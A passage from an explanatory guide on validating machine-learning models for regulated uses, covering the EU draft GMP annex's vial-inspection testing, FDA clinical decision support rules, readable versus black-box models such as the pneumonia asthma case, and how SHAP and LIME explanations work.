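The company first has to describe the intended use in detail. The description would cover the product, the vial size, the camera, the lighting, and both common and rare variations in what the camera will see. Air bubbles, for example, can look like particles, and condensation can hide a crack. The company divides the inputs into subgroups, such as good vials and each type of defect. An expert in the inspection process is responsible for the description, and the company approves it before acceptance testing starts.

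The same kind of expert then defines the acceptance criteria. Overall accuracy would be nearly useless here, because if one vial in a thousand is defective, a model that accepts every vial is 99.9% accurate. The company needs to know how many defective vials the model catches and how many good ones it wrongly rejects. The draft requires the criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces, so the company also has to measure its human inspectors. Brian Drapeau, who has worked on sterile manufacturing, writes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that most companies have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating.

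Suppose the company mixes known defective vials into trays of good ones, gives them to its inspectors and obtains these results:

| Type of vial | Inspectors' result | Criterion for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cracked glass | 95% caught | At least 95% caught |
| Visible particles | 85% caught | At least 85% caught |
| Badly fitted stopper | 99% caught | At least 99% caught |
| Good vials | 2% wrongly rejected | No more than 2% wrongly rejected |

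The test vials must represent the full range of intended use, and each subgroup must be large enough for adequate statistical confidence. The draft does not define "adequate". If the model catches a fraction *p* of cracked vials, the chance that it catches every one of *n* cracked test vials is *p*ⁿ. A model that catches 86% of cracks would therefore still catch all 20 cracked vials in a small test about 5% of the time. To keep the chance of passing a model below the 95% criterion to at most 5%, the company would need 59 cracked vials and no misses. For the 99% criterion for stoppers, it would need 299.

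The company must also check that it labelled the vials correctly, perhaps by having several experts examine them or by sending some to a laboratory. The developers must not have had access to the test data. The draft extends this rule to physical objects, so a cracked vial used in training should generally not reappear in the final test, even in a new photograph. The company records which data it used for testing, when and how often. If developers keep adjusting a failed model against the same vials, those vials gradually become training material.

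Before running the test, the company approves a plan containing the criteria, the steps and the method of calculation. It must investigate and justify any departure from the plan, and any test data it leaves out.

Even when a model meets every criterion, sections 8.1 and 8.2 of the draft add a step that many other regimes might not require. Under section 8.1, the system has to record which features in the test data contributed to each decision, such as the rejection of a vial. Where applicable, the company should use feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to the output, or a heat map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the output. Section 8.2 requires a review of those features, according to risk, as part of approving the test results.

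The heat maps for cracked vials mostly highlight the cracks, but those for vials with particles highlight the base of the glass. A reviewer examines these vials and finds a small code etched there. The laboratory that prepared the particle samples for both training and testing had etched a code on each one to keep track of them. The model learned to reject vials with codes, so it passed the test, but it might miss most particles on the production line, where no vial has a code.

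The company should not approve these results. It needs training samples without codes, a retrained model and fresh test vials. This is the same kind of fault as the ruler in the melanoma photographs. But unlike the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices, the draft annex requires reviewers to look for such faults in the model's behaviour.

The draft does not require the company to test whether the heat maps are faithful to the model, so a misleading map could hide the etched code or raise a false alarm. It also does not specify how many odd-looking features should block approval. A heat map shows only where the decisive information was, so it could highlight the right part of the liquid even when the model confuses bubbles with particles. The reviewers would notice that confusion only by comparing the maps with the test results for vials containing bubbles.

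The test should also log the model's confidence in each decision, where applicable. If confidence is very low, the company should consider having the model mark the vial "undecided", which would send it to a human inspector. After approving the model, the company controls any changes to the model, the camera station or the vials. A new glass supplier might require a new test, and the company has to justify any decision not to run one.

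The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision using its output. The description of the intended use must then include that person's responsibilities, and the company must monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process. If the camera only suggested which vials to reject, the inspectors' training and consistency would become part of the evidence for approval.

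The draft annex may still change. In February, the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) reported about 1,300 comments on it and expected a final document by the end of the year. The agency held a workshop on June 30 and July 1, with an open session for outside experts and then a closed one for the drafting group. The questions in the workshop announcement, EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, mostly concern whether safeguards could make generative and adaptive models acceptable, not the feature review in section 8. Drapeau reports that EMA's inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the fourth quarter. The annex was still a draft on November 4, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A manufacturer building an inspection model now could reasonably plan for sections 8.1 and 8.2, since recording features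 during the test takes much less work than repeating the test later.

### Software that clinicians check for themselves

A 2016 law sets four criteria for the FDA exemption for software whose advice clinicians can check. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the FDA's January 2026 guidance relies on the same legal framework as before. The FDA can change how it interprets the criteria but cannot remove them.

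One of the FDA's examples is software that lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure. It names the clinical guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria, and notes any missing information. This explanation is the actual basis for the recommendation, and a kidney specialist can open the guidelines and check the match.

Machine learning makes this harder. The FDA includes AI among the methods such software may use, and recommends the same plain-language account even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary. If the software used a neural network trained on thousands of patients, the specialist could read that account and judge whether those patients resembled her own, but she could not trace how the network reached its output. A post-hoc explanation might list the patient's age and blood results as the main reasons, but no FDA reviewer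 would have checked whether it accurately reflected how the network worked.

The exemption gives companies a strong reason to explain their software well, because those that qualify do not have to prepare an FDA application or wait for the result. The law firm Katten advises developers who want to stay outside device regulation to invest above all in labelling and screens that support independent clinical judgement. The January guidance probably lets more of them do so. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the FDA's changes that month to this guidance and another on digital health allow more products onto the market without prior FDA review.

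The incentive may also lead companies to make less useful choices. Software that analyses a scan remains a device, so a company might leave out the scan even if it would make the advice more accurate. The criterion on independent review concerns what the company intends clinicians to be able to do, and does not require evidence that they check each recommendation. The FDA mentions that some developers may need to test usability, and it warns against giving clinicians too much information. A company could test whether its explanations work by giving clinicians some wrong recommendations and counting how many they reject.

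Urgent decisions do not qualify, however good the explanation, partly because the FDA expects automation bias to be worse under time pressure. This bias might lead a clinician to follow bad advice, or fail to act because the software gave no warning.

Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA used to deal with urgency under a different criterion, on whether software merely supports a clinician's decision. It now treats urgency as a question of whether independent review is possible, with much the same practical result. Covington also notes that the FDA has not defined "time-critical". Its examples give some indication of where the line falls:

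- Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event can stay outside FDA oversight, but software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours cannot.
- Software that recommends a care pathway for long-term back pain can stay outside, but not software for back pain after an accident that might need immediate treatment.

A tool that predicts deterioration over the next three days would be harder to classify. Its maker could ask the FDA whether it is a device, or design an application on the assumption that it is.

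### Government decisions

Public bodies also approve many of their own systems, often through an impact assessment. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire before putting a system into production and to publish the results. The answers determine which of four impact levels applies to the system. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including peer review from the second level up. People affected by a decision are entitled to a meaningful explanation of it, but this explanation does not replace the assessment.

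In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. If an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety, the agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data and likely effects. The agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in some circumstances, so the final judgement largely stays within the agency.

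Both governments ask what a model could affect before they ask how it works. A model that sorts office supplies and one that helps decide benefit claims could use identical software, but only the second needs a serious explanation. Neither assessment shows that the model works as the department believes, so the department still needs the kind of evidence that bank validators or the vial reviewers would examine.

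### Knowledge and independence

Internal reviewers can usually learn more about a model than outsiders can. They can question the developers, inspect the training data and ask for another test the same day. They may also know things that are missing from the file. The reviewer who found the etched codes could ask the laboratory where the samples came from. An outside assessor would have had only the heat maps, unless the company had mentioned the codes.

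This advantage shrinks when the organisation buys its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. US regulators accept that vendors may withhold code, data or methods, but still expect the bank to validate the product. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and considers a bought-in model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it.

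The main objection to internal review is that reviewers may have an incentive to approve models. Validators may work for the same executives as the developers, and rejecting a model can delay a product or embarrass a colleague. The Federal Reserve recognises this conflict but says the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the validators' position in the organisation. That is true of any single review, but over many reviews, people who depend on the business for promotion may become less willing to stop its projects. Rigour is also hard to judge from outside.

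Outside reviewers have problems too, because an independent reviewer who cannot follow the evidence adds little protection. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that supervisors will need more training even to understand firms' explanations.

Sachin Bhandari, a compliance adviser, describes a case in Pharmaceutical Online that supports both sides. One of his clients, a medicine manufacturer, used AI to rate the seriousness of problems at its factories, and quality staff approved every rating. Months later, a periodic review found that one packaging site had never received a high rating, although some of its problems deserved one. The developers had trained the model on data from a site that made sterile products, and it gave low ratings when it did not find words such as "sterile". The staff who approved the ratings knew the company well, but they saw one plausible answer at a time. The periodic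 review found the pattern by comparing months of results across sites, and inside access to the training history then made it possible to explain it. This is a consultant's account of a single case, but it suggests that what reviewers look at can matter as much as whom they work for.

The possibility of a later inspection gives internal reviewers some protection against pressure. Drapeau describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a manufacturer that had used AI-written specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. A reviewer who can cite such a letter has a better argument for delaying a launch. But inspections come late and cover only some models, so they work best alongside safeguards that apply before use.

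For its most consequential models, an organisation can hire an outside reviewer and give them the same access as its own staff, which E-23 permits. It can also have validators report to someone with no stake in the launch. In either case, it should keep the reviewers' objections, the developers' answers and any changes that followed, because an examiner who sees only the final approval cannot tell whether anyone challenged the model.

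## Choosing between a readable model and a black box

By the time a reviewer opens the file, the applicant has usually decided how much of the model anyone can inspect. There are three broad options:

- **A readable model.** The reviewer examines the model itself.
- **A black box with post-hoc explanations.** The reviewer examines the explanations and the evidence that they are faithful to the model.
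- **A black box with performance evidence alone.** The reviewer sees how well the model does on test cases and where it fails, but gets no account of its reasoning.

The rules may narrow the choice. The ECB expects banks to justify and explain a model's complexity, so performance evidence alone would be hard to defend for a capital model. The FDA's draft guidance does not rule out relying on such evidence alone for medical devices. Where the rules allow either kind of model, the applicant has to weigh the accuracy that a readable model would lose against the faults that reading it might reveal.

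### How readable models work

The imaginary bank's three-line scorecard is easy to check but crude. Two missed payments always count twice as much as one, and debts at 41% of income count the same as debts at 400%.

A short decision tree sorts cases with yes-or-no questions. The first question in the bank's tree might be whether the applicant missed any payments last year. For applicants who missed none, the next question would be whether their debts exceed three times their income. For the others, it would be whether they missed two or more payments. Every applicant ends up at one of four endpoints, and a reviewer can check how many past borrowers reached each one and how many of those defaulted. This tree would also pick out the heavily indebted applicants whom the scorecard always passes. But the number of endpoints can double with each extra level of questions, so a tree ten levels deep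 can have 1,024 endpoints.

An additive model replaces each line of the scorecard with a curve. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, give the general form:

*g*(E[*y*]) = *b*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ)

Each *x* is an input, such as the number of missed payments, and each *f* is a curve that turns that input into a score. *b*₀ is the starting score. E[*y*] is the model's prediction, which for a yes-or-no outcome is a probability *p*. The function *g* converts the prediction to a scale where scores can be added, usually the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The model converts a total score *s* back into a probability with *p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

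Suppose the bank's starting score is −2.9, which corresponds to a 5% chance of default. An applicant gets +1.1 for two missed payments, +0.6 for debts at 45% of income and −0.2 for three years in the same job. The total is −1.4, so the model predicts a 20% chance of default.

The bank can plot each curve, and a reviewer can question any point on it. If the curve for debts jumps at exactly 40% of income, the reviewer might ask whether borrowers become riskier there or loan officers used to treat people above that line differently. Caruana (2022) warned in a talk that jumps at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects.

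Some inputs matter in combination. For example, heavy debts may be worse for someone who has just changed jobs. An additive model can include terms for pairs of inputs, which the developers plot as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues used software that first fits a curve for each input, then looks for pairs that explain what the curves missed. Their model used ten of the 1,035 possible pairs of its 46 inputs.

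An additive model can still be hard to read. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the pair terms in popular methods often have such irregular contours that nobody can meaningfully check them against what experts know. A model can also have too many terms to review. Caruana and colleagues built one with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and they examined the six largest contributions for each of three patients instead of going through the whole model. These local explanations were exact, but they did not amount to a review of the model.

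A curve may not reflect a real relationship in the world. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show noticeably different curves. A reviewer can reasonably ask the developers to train the model several times and show which patterns in the curves persist.

### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a large American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple additive method. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

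The researchers were also testing a less accurate method that produced readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. This would have alarmed any doctor, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population.

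A model that learned this pattern could have recommended sending asthmatic patients home. The hospitals wanted to know who would be in danger if they weren't admitted, but the records showed only who had died after receiving the usual care.

Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not have revealed the fault, because the asthmatic patients among them would also have been sent to intensive care. Suppose 5 of 100 asthmatic patients in the test data died, compared with 11 of 100 patients overall. A model that gave asthmatic patients a 5% risk would look accurate, while one that correctly rated them as at high risk without intensive care would look worse. Testing asthmatic patients separately would have been just as misleading, and a larger sample would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

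The researchers could have removed the asthma pattern from the neural networks, for example by retraining them without asthmatic patients, but they decided against using the networks because they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received especially aggressive care, and a network might have learned to associate pregnancy with lower risk. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could see the number responsible and change it.

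Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients. Their additive model with pairs scored 0.857 on the test patients, ahead of random forests at 0.846 and logistic regression at 0.843. The model associated asthma with lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that patients in the last two groups had also received earlier or more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, notes that the 1990s project missed the chest-pain pattern because the rule-based method never produced a rule about it.

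The heart rate curve revealed a different problem. The data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered normal values as zero. The curve still showed a prediction for a patient with a heart rate of 80, but no data supported it.

Developers can easily repair an additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. This is safer than removing asthma from the data and retraining, which could shift part of the pattern to a related input such as wheezing. Whether the model needs repair depends on its intended use. Caruana points out that the original version is right for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under normal care.

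This case convincingly shows that a fault in the data can survive any amount of testing on similar data, and that a readable model that takes little effort to build can expose the fault even if the applicant plans to use a different model. People often cite the case as proof that black boxes are dangerous, which goes further than the evidence. The project never used the neural networks to decide on patients' care, and nobody looked inside them to confirm that they had learned the asthma pattern, though they very likely had. The discovery also depended on someone knowing that asthma is dangerous. A misleading curve for an obscure blood test might have passed unnoticed.

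### What readable models cost in accuracy

**Tabular data.** Most credit records, and many medical ones, are tables with a row for each case and a column for each input. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful comparison of methods for such data, a public leaderboard based on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. It ranks methods with Elo ratings, as in chess. A method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about ten datasets for every one on which it loses.

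The leaderboard's main readable entry is the Explainable Boosting Machine, an additive model that builds its curves from many small trees and adds some pairs. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a new black-box model, reproduces the rankings as they stood in October 2026:

| Method | Type | Elo rating | Average gap to the best method on each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Pretrained black box | 1,957 | 4.4% |
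| LightGBM | Black box of many decision trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine | Additive model with pairs | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Simple additive model | 988 | 33.8% |

On these ratings, LightGBM should beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about 71% of datasets, though often by a small margin. The two are closer on classification tasks, such as predicting loan default, than on predicting quantities, for which the leaderboard has only 13 datasets. Until recently, a bank could fairly say that a good additive model was nearly as accurate as a black box.

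The newest black boxes make it harder to argue for a readable model. Kumo-Tabular should beat the Explainable Boosting Machine, a readable model, on about 98% of datasets. Models like Kumo-Tabular learn from many other tables in advance, then take the organisation's past records as input alongside each new case. This complicates approval, because an organisation that updates those records has in effect changed the model, even without retraining it. *TabAbax* warns that corrupted or mislabelled records can silently make the predictions worse.

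TabArena also leaves out datasets where conditions change over time, a problem lenders have to worry about. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found better results for additive models on a different collection of 300 datasets. Their own additive model with pairs ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification. When they removed whole regions of the data from training and tested on those regions, their model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. Two datasets account for most of the average advantage, and the test covers gaps in the training data, not a recession that changes how borrowers behave. Still, a model with a small lead on ordinary test cases may lose it on unusual ones.

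The model that Dimitriadis and colleagues tested uses every pair of inputs, so it would be hard to read with forty inputs. Koike's alternative restricts each pair's effect to a simple shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and nearly as accurate as those with pairs. An applicant should therefore test the version that a reviewer could read rather than the most accurate additive model.

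An applicant also cannot settle on one readable method in advance. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared such methods on 216 datasets in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. Explainable Boosting Machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting quantities. For classification there was no stable ranking, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best, so the bank would have to try several.

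**Images and text.** We can infer little from these results about the melanoma software or the vial camera. An additive model could fit a curve for each pixel, but the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself. For text, a model could add up a score for each word, but it would miss the difference between "cancer" and "no sign of cancer".

Researchers have designed neural networks that are easier to inspect. One type first predicts features that people can name, such as an irregular border on a skin lesion, and then bases its diagnosis on those features. Another compares parts of the image with stored examples. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey co-written by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues that such designs need not lose accuracy, even on difficult image benchmarks. That claim predates today's large models, and the designs can be only partly readable. A reviewer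 can follow the step from "irregular border" to "melanoma", but an ordinary neural network still decides whether the border is irregular. Developers also need images that experts have labelled with those features. It is uncertain how much accuracy, if any, a readable model loses on images and text, so an applicant should measure the difference on the task itself.

### A test for whether a model is explainable

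Calling a model readable does not make it so, as the additive model with 4,000 terms shows. *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, by Mike Merry, Pat Riddle and Jim Warren of the University of Auckland, tries to replace the label with something a regulator can check. The December 2025 proposal starts by drawing the model as a network of calculations, from the inputs to the final output. The applicant would then submit:

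1. An explanation of each basic part, with a claim about what the part does and evidence that the claim is true.
2. An explanation of how those parts combine into larger groups, again with evidence.
3. A final explanation of how the groups produce the output.

For PREDICT, the New Zealand heart-risk model, the researchers wrote 12 explanations of basic parts, one for each input. They combined these into four groups, covering demographics, clinical measurements, smoking and other illnesses, and medication. Finally, they wrote one explanation of the whole model.

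According to the entry for age, each extra year raises the risk by 7–8%, based on the model's coefficients. For women, the coefficient is 0.0756, and e^0.0756 = 1.078, an increase of 7.8%. The final explanation covers the formula that turns the total score *η* into a five-year risk. For women, the formula is 1 − 0.9832^exp(*η*). A woman with average measurements and none of the listed risk factors has *η* = 0 and a risk of 1.7%. A woman ten years older but otherwise the same has *η* = 0.756 and a risk of 3.5%.

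A regulator would check that the explanations cover every part of the model and every combination of parts, that the evidence supports each claim, and that the intended audience can understand the result. The PREDICT explanation contains an error that such a check could find. It states that former smokers have a 15–25% higher risk than people who never smoked, but the evidence directly below gives ratios of 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, an increase of only 8–9%. The researchers missed this mistake when they reviewed the AI-written draft. The format made it easy to find by placing the claim next to the evidence.

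The criterion gives sensible results in some awkward cases. A regression with 10,000 inputs would probably fail unless the inputs fell into meaningful groups. Its structure is simple, and the applicant could truthfully explain that all 10,000 effects add up, but most readers would learn nothing from that. Ordinary neural networks fail because they have no obvious parts to explain. Even a tiny one with 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ subsets of connections, and nobody knows which of them, if any, do something a person could describe.

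However, passing the test only shows that the explanation matches the model. The pneumonia model could pass with its asthma term intact, as long as the applicant correctly stated that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Similarly, PREDICT gives people on blood-pressure medication a 34–40% higher risk, because doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at high risk. The researchers explain this clearly, but a clinician who saw only the number might wrongly conclude that stopping the medication would help.

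Merry, Riddle and Warren also describe their criterion as sufficient but not necessary for explainability, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way. A regulator could therefore give models that meet the criterion a quicker review and ask for other evidence about the rest.

### Should approval depend on an explanation?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that organisations should design readable models from the start when decisions have serious consequences, because trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice and could cause great harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, goes further, expressing doubt that any high-stakes decision needs a black box. The 2021 survey is more cautious and recommends readable models "if possible".

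The pneumonia case supports Rudin, because reviewers can see how an additive model uses asthma without a second method to explain it. Her argument is strongest for tables with a modest number of meaningful inputs. It depends heavily on the claim that readable models can be just as accurate, and the 2026 leaderboard has weakened that claim even for tables. If a black box would correctly identify ten more dying patients in every thousand, a hospital that rejects it needs a better reason than a general preference for readable models. It might have one if it suspects the extra accuracy comes from patterns like the asthma rule.

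The philosopher Alex John London made nearly the opposite case in the Hastings Center Report in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still do not fully understand why lithium stabilises mood. They accept such treatments because trials show they help. London argued that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, carefully gathered evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation, and that regulators should limit a model to the tasks for which it has been validated.

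The comparison with drugs is a good one, but drug approval requires more evidence than most model developers provide. A drug trial compares patients who get the drug with patients who don't. The pneumonia researchers had only compared predictions with old records. An equivalent trial would have let the model decide admissions for some patients and doctors for others. That could have exposed the asthma fault, but perhaps only after asthmatic patients had gone home and died. London's argument therefore supports approving a black box after a trial of its actual use, with safeguards, more than approving it on test accuracy alone. Unlike a drug's composition, a model's inputs can also change after approval, whenever a hospital buys new equipment.

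In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued that current methods for explaining single decisions cannot reliably show a clinician whether to trust a model's advice about one patient. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the model found there, and the clinician tends to assume the model found whatever seems medically sensible. They recommended thorough validation instead, though they accepted that explanations can help developers and auditors study a model as a whole.

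Their criticism seriously weakens the claim that a post-hoc explanation makes a black box safe for an operator to use. It applies less to reviewers, who can compare hundreds of explanations. The person who found the etched codes on the vials did so because the heat maps for one type of defect kept highlighting the same odd place. The criticism also doesn't apply in the same way to additive models, whose local explanations are exact, although a clinician can still misread an exact explanation, for instance by treating an association as a cause.

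The usual objection to relying on performance evidence is that tests cover only the conditions in the sample. If a model makes no dangerous errors on 3,000 test cases, the reviewer can be 95% confident that its true rate of such errors is below about 0.1%, but only for cases that arise in the same way. A test with no pregnant patients gives no evidence about how the model performs on them. With a readable model, a doctor can at least see what it would predict for pregnant patients and object before it is used on any.

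This reply is sound, but it applies to explanations too. The heart-rate curve showed what the pneumonia model would do between 40 and 120, but nobody could tell from the curve whether that was correct. An explanation can show where a model's output is a guess or relies on a suspicious pattern, but someone needs outside knowledge or new data to judge it. Requiring an explanation in every case would rule out some useful models, while accepting accuracy alone would let faults like the asthma rule through. It is more sensible to require the applicant to have some way of finding faults that the test data share with the training data. Reading the model is often the cheapest way, but a trial or data from hospitals with different practices may also work.

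### Making the choice

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring what each increase in complexity gains. An applicant could turn that advice into a procedure:

1. **Ask the reviewer which options are open.** If the rules require reasons for individual outputs, performance evidence alone will not be enough.
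2. **Set the minimum worthwhile gain.** The business and the future operators should agree on it before they see any results.
3. **Build upwards.** Start with a scorecard or short tree, then try an additive model without pairs, one with a few pairs, and finally a black box. Give each a fair amount of tuning, and test them all on the same cases, preferably from a later period or another site.
4. **Translate the differences into consequences.** Suppose that, with the same number of refusals, the bank's scorecard catches 60 of 100 defaulters, the additive model 68 and the black box 70. The additive model is clearly worth the extra work, but the last two defaulters may not justify a black box.
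5. **Have experts read the best readable model.** They should look for effects of past treatment or policy, strange jumps and regions without data. If they find a serious fault in the data, correct it and repeat the comparison, because some of the black box's advantage may have come from that fault.
6. **Choose, and record the reasons.** Include the results for the models that lost.

| Option | What favours it | What counts against it |
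|---|---|---|
| **Readable model** | Inputs that experts understand; a small loss of accuracy; records shaped by past decisions | Images, sound or text; too many terms to read; a large loss of accuracy with serious consequences |
| **Black box with post-hoc explanations** | A large, repeatable gain; reviewers who can study explanations in bulk | Explanations that fail tests of faithfulness; operators who would rely on them for single cases |
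| **Black box with performance evidence alone** | Outcomes that soon show whether the model was right; a trial of actual use; a safe fallback | Rare but severe failures; conditions that often change; outcomes that depend on how people were treated |

The bank would probably choose the additive model for its mortgages. The vial manufacturer has few alternatives to a neural network, and the draft GMP annex would require it to study heat maps or similar evidence. Performance evidence alone might be enough for a model that sorts incoming scans so that radiologists see urgent ones first. The radiologists would still have to read every scan promptly, and a trial would have to show that patients with urgent findings get treated sooner.

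An applicant who chooses a black box should still keep the best readable model. Running it on the same cases takes little extra work, and the cases where their outputs differ most are a good place for the reviewer to start.

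## Producing explanations and testing whether they are true

PIC/S's draft rules for medicine factories give SHAP, LIME and heat maps as examples of ways to explain a black-box model. All three are kinds of feature attribution, and software can produce them for almost any model, whether or not they accurately reflect how it works. The applicant therefore has to test their accuracy before showing them to a reviewer.

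### SHAP

SHAP adapts a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) treats a model's inputs as the team and its prediction as the winnings.

Suppose the bank's tree model gives an applicant a 30% risk of default and, to keep the arithmetic short, uses only her income and her missed payments. The bank first calculates what the model would predict on average if it knew only some of these facts:

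| Facts known | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Income only | 14% |
| Missed payments only | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

The explanation has to divide the 20-point rise between the two facts, and how much each one adds depends on which is considered first. If the bank starts with income, the risk rises by 4 points, and missed payments then add 16. If it starts with missed payments, the risk rises by 12 points, and income then adds 8. SHAP averages each fact's contribution across the two orders, so income gets (4 + 8) / 2 = 6 points and missed payments get (16 + 12) / 2 = 14, which sum to 20.

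For any number of inputs, the formula is:

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

*F* is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out input *i*. *v*(*S*) is the average prediction given only the values of the inputs in *S*, so the second bracket is the change in that average when *i* is added to *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With two inputs, this share is always ½.

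Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way of dividing a prediction among a model's inputs that has three properties. The shares add up to the prediction, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

Even with these properties, a SHAP value does not predict how the model's output would change if an input changed. If the bank hid the missed payments from the model and kept the income, the prediction would fall from 30% to 14%. That is a drop of 16 points, but the SHAP value for the missed payments is 14 points. A credit officer therefore should not tell the applicant that a clean record would cut her predicted risk by 14 points.

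Forty inputs form about a trillion groups, too many to calculate one by one. A version called KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of groups, so its results vary a little from run to run. TreeSHAP calculates the values exactly for models made of decision trees, so it is the obvious choice for the bank.

### Baselines and correlated inputs

The numbers in the example depend on whom the bank compares the applicant with. The 10% was the average prediction for all applicants. If the bank compared her only with people with the same income, the starting point would be 14%. Income would then add nothing in either order, and missed payments would get all 16 remaining points. Both explanations of the same prediction are correct, but the first explains why it differs from the average for all applicants, and the second why it differs from the average for people with her income.

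This comparison point is called the baseline. Sarpong and Commey's survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), treats dependence on the baseline as a fault only when someone fails to state the baseline or presents the result as the only possible one. A developer who wanted to play down the role of income could choose the second baseline, so a reviewer should also ask why the developer chose the one they used.

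Inputs that go together create a harder problem. In the district described earlier, everyone had missed payments, and nobody elsewhere had. Suppose the model uses only the postcode and gives people from that district a 30% risk, against an average of 10%. The bank has two ways to fill in a fact that the model is supposed not to know:

- **Use values from random applicants.** The postcode gets 20 points and missed payments get none. This correctly describes the model's calculation, but the bank has to run the model on people from that district with clean records, and its data contain no such people.
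- **Use values only from applicants who share the known facts.** Anyone with missed payments must come from the district, so either fact alone raises the prediction to 30%. Each gets 10 points, although the model never uses missed payments.

Researchers call these the interventional and conditional versions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, then simplified the calculation by assuming that inputs are independent, which gives the interventional version. The choice can change the answer completely, so a file that reports "the SHAP value" without naming the version is incomplete. For tree models, Sarpong and Commey recommend using the interventional version by default and discussing the conditional one where inputs are closely linked. This default suits a reviewer, who mainly wants to know what the model computes.

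### LIME

LIME explains one output by fitting a simple formula to the model's behaviour near that case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a model that marks customer complaints as urgent, it would work like this:

1. Split the complaint into words.
2. Make several thousand copies, each with some words removed at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
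4. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
5. Fit a formula that adds up a score for each word, using no more than about ten words.
6. Report those words and their scores.

LIME finds the formula *g* that minimises Σ *π*(*z*)[*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]², where *f*(*z*) is the model's output for copy *z* and *π*(*z*) is that copy's weight for closeness.

The formula may fit badly if the model's output changes in a complicated way even close to the original. An applicant can measure how well the formula fits the copies and should report that figure with the explanation. The formula also cannot express some reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". LIME hides patches of a photograph to see which ones matter, so it cannot show that the model relies on a tint present in every patch.

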